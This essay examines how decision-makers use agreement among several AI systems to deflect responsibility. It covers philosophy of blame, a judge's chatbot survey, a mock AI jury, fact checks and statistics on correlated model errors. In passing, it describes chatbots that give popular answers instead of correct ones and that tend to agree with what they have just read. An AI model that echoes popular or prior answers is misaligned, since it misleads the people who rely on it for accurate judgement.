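# Responsibility laundering through appeals to AI consensus

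## What is responsibility laundering, and what does citing several AI systems add?

Responsibility laundering means presenting one's own decision as the product of another person, body or system to avoid answering for it. Officials and managers have long used committees, outside experts and consultants in this way. A decision-maker can now also put a question to several AI systems, act on their shared answer, and point to the agreement if the decision turns out badly. Research on the subject comes from moral philosophy, from political science on how officials avoid blame, from experiments on how people judge those who delegate to machines, and from law.

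In an invented case, the director of a district hospital is deciding whether to close its maternity unit, which is short of midwives and loses money. She writes a summary of the unit's staffing, costs and birth numbers, gives it to five AI systems made by different companies, and asks each whether the unit should close. All five recommend closing it, and she does. Four months later a woman in labour bleeds heavily during the fifty-minute drive to the next hospital and suffers a lasting injury. At a press conference the director says five independent systems agreed.

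The director is the convener, the person or organisation that chooses the systems, asks them the question and has the power to act on the answer. The five systems form an AI panel, which is any two or more AI systems that answer the same question for a convener, whether separately or after deliberating together. Their agreement is an AI consensus.

### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who is responsible, which the director's statement seems to answer, has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, building on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

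Causal responsibility is the broadest. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be a cause of the outcome, not necessarily the main one. They suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the director had resolved to close the unit if at least three of the five systems recommended it, and all five did. No single system was pivotal, because changing its answer would have left four recommendations and the same outcome. But any three recommendations, together with the director's rule and her signature, were sufficient for closure, and each of the three was necessary to that set, so every system counts as a cause. The director was also a cause, and she was pivotal because the unit could not be closed without her signature. If she had made up her mind before asking, however, the five answers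 did not cause the closure, and someone reading the transcripts afterwards could not tell the difference.

Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. According to Porter and colleagues, an outcome is morally attributable to someone who caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, that person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The director meets the first three conditions, since longer journeys are a foreseeable result of closing a maternity unit. The fourth depends on details such as whether she arranged extra ambulance cover. On this account, the AI systems fail the second condition because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Porter and colleagues also report that most philosophers deny such systems moral agency, though for varying reasons (no consciousness,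 no understanding, no capacity to act from reasons of their own).

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) distinguishes it from responsibility, which here means having contributed to an outcome, and argues that the people held accountable for an outcome should be those who contributed to it. Often they are different people. The chair of the hospital's board, for example, might have to answer to a health ministry for a closure he or she had opposed. Thompson also notes that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that the gesture tends to cut short the search for anyone else who was responsible.

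Blame is the fault people assign to someone, fairly or not. Reporters may blame the AI companies, and the patient's family may blame the ambulance crew. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

Only a legal person can be legally liable. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, but the hospital is one. In the common-law tort of negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An employer may also be liable for an employee's wrong, so the hospital could end up paying for a fault that was morally the director's.

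"Five independent systems agreed" is at most a statement about causes. It deflects responsibility only if listeners accept it as an answer to one of the other questions.

### Honest reliance, over-trust and the responsibility gap

Taking advice is still reasonable. A director who closed a maternity unit without consulting anybody would deserve more criticism than one who asked widely, and asking several AI systems is a sensible way to look for an objection that one of them missed. Suppose the director had told the press that she closed the unit, then explained what she asked the systems, what they answered and why their answers persuaded her. The same five recommendations would then be her reasons, and people could challenge her on them. In the laundered version, she presents the recommendations as if they had made the decision. Philosophers call a related wrong "agency laundering", which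 means obscuring one's moral responsibility by letting a technology or process appear to act.

It is hard for an outsider to tell honest reliance from laundering, because laundering involves a purpose. *Multiple agents, blame games and public policy-making*, a case study of council mergers in the Australian state of New South Wales, does not claim that ministers engaged experts solely to avoid blame, since nobody can know a minister's motives. It does suggest two warning signs of laundering, discarding expertise after obtaining it and bringing in several experts with similar skills. The second sign is of little use with an AI panel, because five general-purpose language models have similar skills almost by definition, and even a sincere director who consulted them would show it.

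Motives can also be mixed. According to Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game*, by the political scientist Christopher Hood, Hood points out that a new advisory board may both deflect future blame and improve an organisation. Conduct is probably a better guide than motive. If the director would have closed the unit even if the panel had recommended keeping it open, and she stopped answering questions about the closure after citing the panel, an outsider is unlikely to find much stronger evidence of laundering.

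Over-trust differs from laundering because it is a mistake about how good the advice is and need not involve any wish to hide behind it. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, draws on research suggesting that AI recommendations strongly influence practitioners even when they are generally aware of the systems' limits. One of her examples is COMPAS, a single program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts were supposed to treat the score as one consideration among several, but she writes that it has frequently become a stand-alone tool in practice. A director who over-trusts her panel sincerely believes that five matching answers settled the matter, but that does not clear her of blame. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A director who never checked whether the panel had the ambulance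 times looks negligent. The same person can also over-trust the panel on one occasion and use it to launder responsibility on another.

A true responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn’t me!* gives the example of a fully automated recruitment system whose bias leads it to reject a Black applicant. A prejudiced recruiter would clearly be responsible for such a rejection, but here no person makes the discriminatory decision, and some philosophers conclude that in some such cases nobody is responsible. Others disagree. Porter and colleagues argue that, unless responsibility can simply disappear, it must trace back to the people and institutions that built and used the system. The hospital case is not a gap on either view, because a person made the decision, could have decided differently and could foresee the possible consequences.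 When the director cites her panel, she invites the public to think there is a gap.

### Many hands and older forms of cover

The invitation is plausible because of what Thompson calls the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Punishing individuals risks punishing people who could not have prevented the harm, while punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

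Thompson does not think the problem excuses everyone. He argues that if the plea "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" excused one person, it would excuse everyone else for the same reason. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient action been present. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Even if nobody is responsible for "worse maternity care in the district", somebody is responsible for closing the unit before arranging more ambulances. He concedes that in great disasters the individual faults, added together, can seem far smaller than the harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are less willing to concede a shortfall in responsibility, and argue that philosophers who find one in joint action do so too quickly.

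An AI panel is an unusual case of the problem of many hands. A committee of five doctors would add five people who might each bear some of the responsibility, but if Porter and colleagues are right, five AI systems add five causes and no one who can bear any. Each system has developers, but they are remote from this decision and probably never knew of it. Consulting the panel therefore adds no one closely involved in the closure who could share the director's responsibility.

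The director might want the appearance of more because it helps her avoid blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, gave the standard explanation for why politicians do this. Voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. They pass the buck, find scapegoats, and even surrender discretion that could have earned them credit. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, is less pessimistic about the results, arguing that blaming can help establish who is responsible. He sorts the methods of avoidance into presentational strategies (such as spin and timing), policy strategies (choosing policies and procedures that attract little blame) and agency strategies (moving formal responsibility to somebody else). The director's deflection is mostly presentational. Consulting an AI panel resembles an agency strategy, but she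 has moved no formal responsibility and keeps the same authority over the unit.

The New South Wales council mergers are the nearest human precedent for citing a panel of AI systems. The state government launched a reform package called "Fit for the Future" in 2014 and began merging councils the next year, aiming to cut their number by more than a quarter. Six "independent" agencies took part. According to *Multiple agents, blame games and public policy-making*, when a politician uses a single expert, the blame may shift to the expert, be shared between them, or return to the politician more strongly because the public decides that the exercise was a sham. Using several experts also allows what the study calls "blame destruction", in which the politician tries to convince citizens that expert opinion favours the policy so heavily that there is nothing to blame anyone for. If that fails, critics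 still have to explain why they know better than all the experts, and some will keep quiet.

The result was mostly confusion. The agencies gave contradictory opinions, tried to shift blame to one another and argued about what earlier advice had meant. The chair of one review panel later complained that academics had misrepresented the panel's merger options as recommendations.

Hiring consultants is another old way to deflect blame. *Hired to be fired* (2011) argues that top managers hire them partly because they are expendable. If a risky change fails, the managers have a scapegoat, and the consulting firm itself suffers little. This is a theoretical argument, not evidence of how often it happens. The way consultants work also makes blame hard to trace. An article from 360info points out that clients often help produce the advice they buy and may not want their part in it made visible. Sturdy,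 Kirkpatrick and Veronesi (2025), in *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector*, list this co-production among the problems of governing such work, along with secrecy justified as commercial confidentiality. The hospital director likewise helped produce her panel's advice, because she wrote the summary that all five systems relied on.

Deflecting blame can also backfire. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who took the blame during crises kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. A hospital director does not face voters, so the finding applies only loosely there.

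### From one system to several

Decision-makers already cite single systems to deflect responsibility. When the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers of its rival Lufthansa noticed a sharp rise in fares, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for reacting to demand. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that this did little to calm the public, and quotes the reply of Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Lufthansa's defense was obviously weak because the system was its own and nobody else's system had backed it up.

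A panel may not repair that weakness, because the five systems may not be independent of one another or of the hospital director. They look like checks on one another because they come from different companies and she built none of them. But they may have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction. Their independence from the director is also doubtful, because she chose them and supplied the facts. Human panels have the same problem. In New South Wales, the review panel that proposed the mergers relied heavily on financial assessments by the state's own Treasury Corporation, so two of the supposedly independent opinions were partly the same.

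Agreement also changes what a critic has to argue. A midwife who opposes the closure can say that a single system is unreliable, or that another would have answered differently, but when five systems agree, she appears to be disputing a body of expert opinion. This is blame destruction again, but a convener can assemble an AI panel in an afternoon, whereas New South Wales needed years and six agencies.

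Human advisers leave a record of their disagreements in minutes and minority reports, and some go to the newspapers. Such disagreements did much to muddle the New South Wales reforms. A unanimous AI panel produces no minority report, and none of the systems will object a month later that the director misread its advice. One answer may still express doubts, perhaps in a caveat on its second page, but someone has to find them.

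Nobody can call the panel to account either. An inquiry can summon a consultant, ask what the client wanted to hear, and recommend that the hospital never hire that firm again. It can put the same question to the five systems again, but that produces a new answer and isn't the same as cross-examining a witness. The systems also have no job or reputation of their own to lose. This protects the director from contradiction, but it also leaves her with a poor scapegoat. According to the New South Wales study, shifting blame completely depends partly on a delegate who is willing to accept it, and an AI system can neither accept blame nor suffer for it.

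## Who has appealed to agreement among AI systems so far?

The hospital director is a made-up example, but real people and organisations have asked several AI systems the same question and publicised their agreement. They include a federal judge, a law professor, a group of researchers writing in a newspaper, a campaign group and the makers of consumer products. Most used the agreement as evidence for a claim, not as an excuse for a decision that had hurt someone.

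### A judge's question to three chatbots

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, used chatbots to help interpret the phrase "physically restrained" in the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber if anyone was physically restrained during the crime. Joseph Deleon had pointed a handgun at a convenience-store cashier, taken the cash, and left within about a minute. Nothing in the record showed that he had touched the cashier. The trial judge applied the increase, and Deleon appealed.

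The chatbots could not have changed the result. Writing for the court in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), Rosenbaum explained that earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions applied the increase to any robber who left a victim no choice but to comply, and that the three judges had to follow them. All three upheld the sentence, though they thought those decisions were wrong and wanted the full court to reconsider them.

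Newsom described his experiment in a concurrence, an opinion in which a judge agrees with the outcome but gives separate reasons. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained", so he asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning. The answer matched what he had already assumed, and he did not want to rely on it just for that reason, so he asked Claude, which gave much the same definition. When he asked Claude again, he got a slightly different answer. This unsettled him because a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time.

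He therefore asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The thirty answers differed in length and examples, but Newsom found a "common core", which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, applied by bodily contact or with a device. On this reading, pointing a gun at a cashier does not physically restrain the cashier. ChatGPT and Claude used "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers" in every answer. Gemini did not always use those terms, but its examples, such as holding someone or tying them up, also involved tangible force.

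Newsom had several reasons for trusting the result. He took the similarity of the answers as a sign that the models were close to the right one, and wildly different answers would have lowered his confidence. He also learned that chatbots vary their wording by design, through a setting called temperature. When one of his law clerks set it to zero in a version of OpenAI's model, the definition was basically the same. Newsom compared the thirty answers to an ideal survey of every living speaker of American English. People would phrase their definitions differently, and what the definitions had in common would be the ordinary meaning. What the models' answers had in common also matched the result of Rosenbaum's more traditional method of looking up "physically" and "restrained" separately and combining the definitions.

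The survey comparison is the weakest of these reasons, because the thirty answers came from three models rather than thirty speakers. All ten of Gemini's answers open with the same sentence. Asking one model ten times shows how stable its answer is, but adds no evidence of anyone else's usage.

Newsom printed all thirty answers in an appendix, so readers can check this. Some of the answers could also help the other side. Four of Claude's ten list blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint, and a robber can do that without touching anybody. Rosenbaum's concurrence mentions a First Circuit case that applied the increase to robbers who pointed guns, told their victims not to move and blocked one victim's path. The four answers would not have helped the case against Deleon much, since he robbed the cashier across a counter, but they make the common core less uniform than Newsom's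 summary suggests.

Newsom, the convener, did nearly the opposite of laundering responsibility. He disclosed his question, the models he used and his own prior view. He admitted that the experiment was small and "not perfectly scientific", and he used the models only to supplement dictionaries and the other usual tools. He also pointed out that he had asked what the phrase meant in general, whereas some researchers had asked models to apply such terms to the facts of a case. His legal conclusion remained his own, and a critic could dispute it without having to explain away the chatbots' answers.

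### A jury of three chatbots

In a mock trial at the University of North Carolina (UNC) in October 2025, an AI panel gave the verdict instead of advising a human decision-maker. Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, designed the trial and presided as judge. According to UNC School of Law's *Law School Students to Argue Before Jury of AI Programs* (2025), he set it in 2036, under a fictional law that replaces human jurors with AI systems to reduce bias and reasoning errors.

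Kennedy adapted the facts from a juvenile case in which he had been the defence lawyer. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where one student in ten was Black. Prosecutors accused him of helping to rob a white 15-year-old by standing behind the victim and looking menacing while another student demanded money. Justus testified that he had never moved towards the boy and knew nothing about a robbery. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script. As the trial went on, a university librarian, Rolando Rodriguez, converted their speech to text and fed it to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

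UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, citing the victim's immediate and consistent identification of Justus. Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok initially responded that it was "torn". The systems then responded to one another over several rounds, which took nearly 13 minutes according to Cade, in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*. All three concluded that Justus was not guilty because the prosecution had not proved that he shared the other student's criminal intent. In the real case, a judge had quickly convicted the defendant, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals had upheld the conviction.

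"Unanimous" is accurate, but only one of the three systems clearly favoured acquittal at the start. ChatGPT may have changed its answer because the other two had better arguments, or because language models tend to agree with what they have just read, and a single trial cannot show which. Newsom's thirty answers do not raise this problem, since he opened a new chat each time and no model saw another's response.

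The contrast with the real verdict is also hard to interpret. The AI jurors read a transcript of a student performance, while the judge in the real case heard the actual witnesses. UNC School of Law refers to "consistent human convictions", but the only conviction it documents is the judge's. Kennedy's remark that a real court would convict "a number of times" is an experienced lawyer's estimate.

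Two panelists in the discussion after the trial were sharply critical. Eisha Jain, a law professor, called the exercise "absolutely dystopian". She said human jurors draw on their own lives, for instance by remembering how they judged situations at 15, and do not talk as though they were presenting legal arguments. She found no such personal reflection in the AI deliberation. She also doubted that an AI jury would consider nullification, a jury's power to acquit despite sufficient evidence because it thinks the case should never have come to a criminal court.

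Matthew Kotzen, who chairs the philosophy department, questioned whether the systems could apply the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, which assumes that a juror has some picture of what happened. He said nobody knows whether a model that predicts the next word has one. He pointed to confidence scores of about 0.55 from models that described themselves as undecided. If 0.55 means a 55 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, it falls far short of that standard, and the right vote is not guilty. So the systems may have agreed on a verdict without applying the standard.

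Jon Guze, a legal fellow at the John Locke Foundation, objected in Cade's article that an AI jury would be illegal under current US law, and that reading a transcript is no substitute for watching and hearing a witness. He also rejected the idea that AI jurors would be impartial, because people write the text the systems learn from and other people curate how they use it.

The verdict affected nobody. Kennedy opposes AI jurors in criminal cases because he thinks people whose liberty is at stake want and need other people to judge them. But he also asked whether the public might come to see AI systems as legitimate judges after ten years of taking medical and financial advice from them. If so, people would be much less sceptical of a convener who cited an AI panel.

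### Five chatbots as fact-checkers

The clearest public appeal to agreement among AI systems as proof is a 2025 *Washington Post* article by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian. Sonnenfeld is a professor at the Yale School of Management, and Tian is research director of the Yale Chief Executive Leadership Institute. The three asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity twenty questions about President Trump's most repeated claims. In passages quoted by International Finance's *AI unfiltered*, they describe the systems as "completely independent", with no known ideological filters, and compare their method to a statistician's check of inter-rater reliability.

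By their count, most of the five models rejected Trump's position on each of the 20 questions. They classed the answers to 16 questions as consistent and firm, and all five models rejected the claim on 15 of those. According to Raw Story's *Demolished*, the article ended by inviting readers to choose whether the president was wrong or the technology was a failure.

The models could also be right about most of the claims and wrong about a few. Some of the questions were not purely factual. Whether tariffs will cause inflation is a forecast, and whether other countries take "advantage" of the United States on trade is partly a value judgment (ChatGPT answered no in general, but yes in some areas). Inter-rater reliability measures only whether raters agree, so raters who share a mistake still score well. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that most of the models it asked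 about an AI-generated picture of an aircraft cabin window wrongly identified it as real.

A later column also made the result sound stronger than it was. Corporate Board Member's *Beware ‘AI Think’*, whose author describes the fact check as joint work with Yale colleagues, reports that five leading models correctly labelled 20 of Trump's assertions as false. Readers would naturally take this to mean that all five models rejected all 20 assertions, but the original article reported a majority on some questions and unanimity on others. The change was probably careless rather than deliberate, since the column makes the claim in passing while warning company directors not to treat AI systems as objective authorities. A convener with something to hide could summarise a split AI panel in the same way.

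Sonnenfeld has also been much more critical of the same five systems. In *Why AI is Getting Less Reliable*, Sonnenfeld and Lipman (2025) argue that chatbots often give popular answers instead of correct ones. They asked the five systems identical questions and got different, sometimes opposite, answers. One question was whether Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was Joe Biden's fault. ChatGPT's answer was a plain no, while Grok's was that people had debated Biden's foreign policy as a contributing factor. International Finance lists the same question among those in the *Washington Post* test, where it counted as evidence that the systems were accurate.

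Other people have treated agreement among chatbots as evidence against the companies that make them. In October 2025, after Trump had helped broker a deal between Israel and Hamas, the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked five chatbots about the use of "antisemitic" and "fascist" to describe him. None condemned the terms outright, and the group took this as evidence that the AI companies were defending left-wing rhetoric. Like the Yale researchers, the group was deciding only what to publish and did not need the systems to justify an official decision.

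### Products that display a consensus

Some products now let anyone consult a panel of AI models. truth-bot (2026), a fact-checking website still in beta, ran Trump's February 2026 State of the Union address through models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It reports checking 29 claims, which it grades as True, Truthy, Unverifiable, Falsey or False. The site gives the speech a "mixed verdict" overall and displays beside it a "Model Consensus" of 14 percent, which is what full agreement on four of the 29 claims would give.

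That figure is much lower than the *Washington Post* article's 16 questions out of 20, although both exercises tested the same president's claims and used chatbots from the same four companies. Much of the gap probably comes from how agreement was counted. On a five-grade scale, three models that choose False and one that chooses Falsey do not fully agree, although all four reject the claim. The Yale researchers counted whether the models rejected it. They also chose claims that Trump repeats often, whereas truth-bot worked through a single speech. A convener who wants to report more agreement can therefore do so partly by using broader categories.

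IndiaAGI.ai instead puts a user's question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek together and returns a single merged "Consensus Answer", according to *Stand-alone WISE* (2025), a blog post promoting the service. The post claims that the chatbots are more honest as a team because they criticise themselves and admit their limitations. As proof, it invites doubtful readers to ask the five chatbots on the site whether their joint answer beats their separate ones. A favourable reply would be poor evidence, because the chatbots would be assessing themselves.

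Such services also split the convener's role. The company chooses the systems and decides how to combine their answers, while the user asks the question and acts on the result. A hospital director who used one could truthfully say she had not picked the five systems, but she would still have picked the service. She might also know less about any disagreement among the systems than if she had read the five answers herself.

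### The nearest case with real harm

There appears to be no reported case from 2025 or 2026 of an official defending a harmful decision by citing agreement among several AI systems, though an executive who did so inside a company might never make the news. The closest case involved one system, ChatGPT. In 2025, two young staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, went to the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and films. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how they gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

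ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted all of the classifications and ended more than 1,400 grants. When grant recipients sued, the government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided "context" and had not tainted the final decisions.

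In May 2026 a federal court held the terminations unconstitutional. It understood the government's argument as "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it, because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its justification. Using five chatbots would not obviously have helped, since DOGE would still have done all of this. It might even have weakened the government's case. Ascher notes that the blunt exchange with ChatGPT gave the court unusually direct evidence of a discriminatory motive. Five chatbots would have produced five such exchanges for every grant.

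## How much evidence is agreement among AI systems?

When the hospital director tells reporters that five independent systems agreed, she implies that closing the unit was probably right. How strongly their agreement supports her depends on how often each system is right about such questions and how often all five are wrong together. If five reliable systems make unrelated mistakes, their unanimous answer is almost certainly correct, but if they always make the same mistakes, it is no stronger evidence than one system's answer.

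### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a group is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), approaching certainty. For example, if each voter is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time and a majority of five about 94 percent.

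An AI panel can fail any of these conditions. Whether to close a maternity unit is partly a question of values, which may have no correct answer, and on an unusual question the systems may be wrong more often than right. People most easily take independence for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because the voters do not influence one another. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method, and such common causes make their mistakes coincide. Common causes for the director's panel include her summary and the public text that all five systems probably learned from.

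One way to keep using the theorem is to hold the common causes fixed. Given this particular summary, the systems' remaining mistakes might well be independent. But each system must then be more likely right than wrong given the same summary, and it may not be if the summary leaves out the ambulance times. If each system is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right about 32 percent of the time, and adding systems makes the majority less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because realistic decisions almost never satisfy both conditions.

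### What a unanimous answer is worth

The director's panel was unanimous, which is stronger evidence than a bare majority. For K independent advisers who are each right with probability p, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous answer is correct as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

On a yes-or-no question, K advisers are unanimous if all are right, which has probability p^K, or all are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that a unanimous panel is right is therefore p^K divided by the sum of these probabilities. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p^K gives the formula.

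If five systems are each right 80 percent of the time, (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and 0.25 to the fifth power is about 0.001. The formula then gives 1/1.001, or about 99.9 percent. Out of 100,000 questions, all five systems would be right on 32,768 and all five wrong on 32, and they would disagree on the rest.

Now suppose that on half of all questions the five answer as one system, while on the other half they remain independent.

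- On the 50,000 independent questions, all five are right on 16,384 and all five wrong on 16.
- On the other 50,000 they always agree. They are right on 40,000 and wrong on 10,000.
- Altogether they are unanimous on 66,400 questions and right on 56,384 of those, which is about 85 percent.

So about one unanimous answer in seven is wrong, instead of one in a thousand. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each is still right 80 percent of the time.

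### How often different models make the same mistake

The figure of one half was invented for the example, but researchers have measured the real overlap in several ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Because two accurate models will agree on many correct answers, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the wrong answers matched. They matched 60 percent of the time on Helm and 42 percent on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with the 33 and 13 percent that random choice among the wrong options would produce. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their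 departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes. But pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes than pairs of weak ones, even when they came from different companies. A director who picked the best model from each of five companies would therefore get answers that are less independent than the number of companies suggests.

Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to attract even unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this. For each pair among 38 models, it used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Pairs still failed together more often than this stricter baseline predicted. The excess was about half as large among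 the pairs whose free-form writing differed most in its underlying patterns, so choosing models carefully could reduce shared failure without eliminating it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found even more overlap among 15 models answering 305 four-option questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the majority vote often missed it.

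Majority voting was a good choice for anyone who did not know which of the 15 models was best. The models averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of them, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The vote lost to Gemini partly because the models shared mistakes, but also because every model's vote counted equally, including that of the weakest, which scored 0.577.

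### Why three forecasters can be worth 1.2

Deciding whether to close a maternity unit is more like making a forecast than answering a legal quiz, because the director needs to know what will happen to patients afterwards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was the probability it gave the event minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

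The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly in step. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the outcomes might have been in the training data. Without the questions where this seemed likely, the correlation was 0.78.

The effect on a panel follows from a standard result about averages. Suppose each forecaster's errors have variance v, a measure of how widely they scatter. If k forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, the error of their average forecast has variance

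(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three forecasters and a correlation of 0.77, the variance of the average is (v/3) × 2.54, or about 0.85v. Averaging n independent forecasters would leave a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which here is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Averaging the three models therefore removes about 15 percent of the variance, whereas averaging three independent forecasters would remove 67 percent. Even a hundred models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", and averaging does not remove a shared bias.

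The correlation of 0.77 measures how closely the models' errors matched, not how much of their reasoning was the same. If three forecasters all give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors match exactly, though none of them has made a mistake. Unforeseeable events will have raised the models' correlation in the same way. The figure is still the right one for calculating how much averaging helps, because consulting more forecasters does not make such events more predictable.

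Newer models do not seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response to a prompt in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across six leading models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company. Adding five small open models to the six raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the small models mostly made different mistakes.

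Even so, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models were much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. It does show that adding systems brings rapidly diminishing returns. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a simple mathematical model of correlated votes, any positive correlation leaves a majority vote with some error that adding voters cannot remove.

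### When there is too little disagreement

Independent advisers who sometimes make mistakes should disagree fairly often. Five such systems, each right 80 percent of the time, would all give the same answer on only about a third of questions. Sasahara and colleagues propose using this expected disagreement to detect hidden dependence. They count a panel as split when at least two advisers are on each side, and calculate how often independent advisers of a given accuracy would split. If a real panel splits less often, they use the term "dissent deficit" for the part of the shortfall that easy questions and differences in the advisers' accuracy can't explain.

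Their simulations show how large the effect of a shared influence could be. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time would split on about 95 percent of questions. That share fell to 82.5 percent when the simulated advisers shared a weak hidden influence, and to 63 percent when the influence was stronger. The chance that all 14 were wrong rose much more steeply, from one question in 20 million to about one in 2,000 with the weak influence and one in 66 with the stronger one. A user who saw only the answers could not tell these unanimous mistakes from correct answers that were also unanimous.

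The method is still untested on real panels, and its results are easy to misread. In the *Washington Post* fact check of President Trump's claims, all five chatbots rejected the claim on at least 15 of 20 questions, far more than the third expected of independent systems that are right 80 percent of the time. But if the claims were easy to check and each chatbot was right 95 percent of the time, fully independent chatbots would still all agree on 15 or 16 of the 20. The hospital director cannot use the method on her one question, because a deficit only appears over many questions.

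*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that additional agreement can make a conclusion less likely, an effect called the paradox of unanimity. In its main example, witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. A witness identifies a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. But if the police run the line-up badly, perhaps by including only one person who fits the description, nine witnesses in ten choose the suspect, guilty or not. Even if this happens in just one line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Human memory is so unreliable that ten correct identifications in a row would be extraordinary, which makes a bad line-up a more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning behind an ancient Jewish rule that a defendant went free if all the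 judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, voted to convict.

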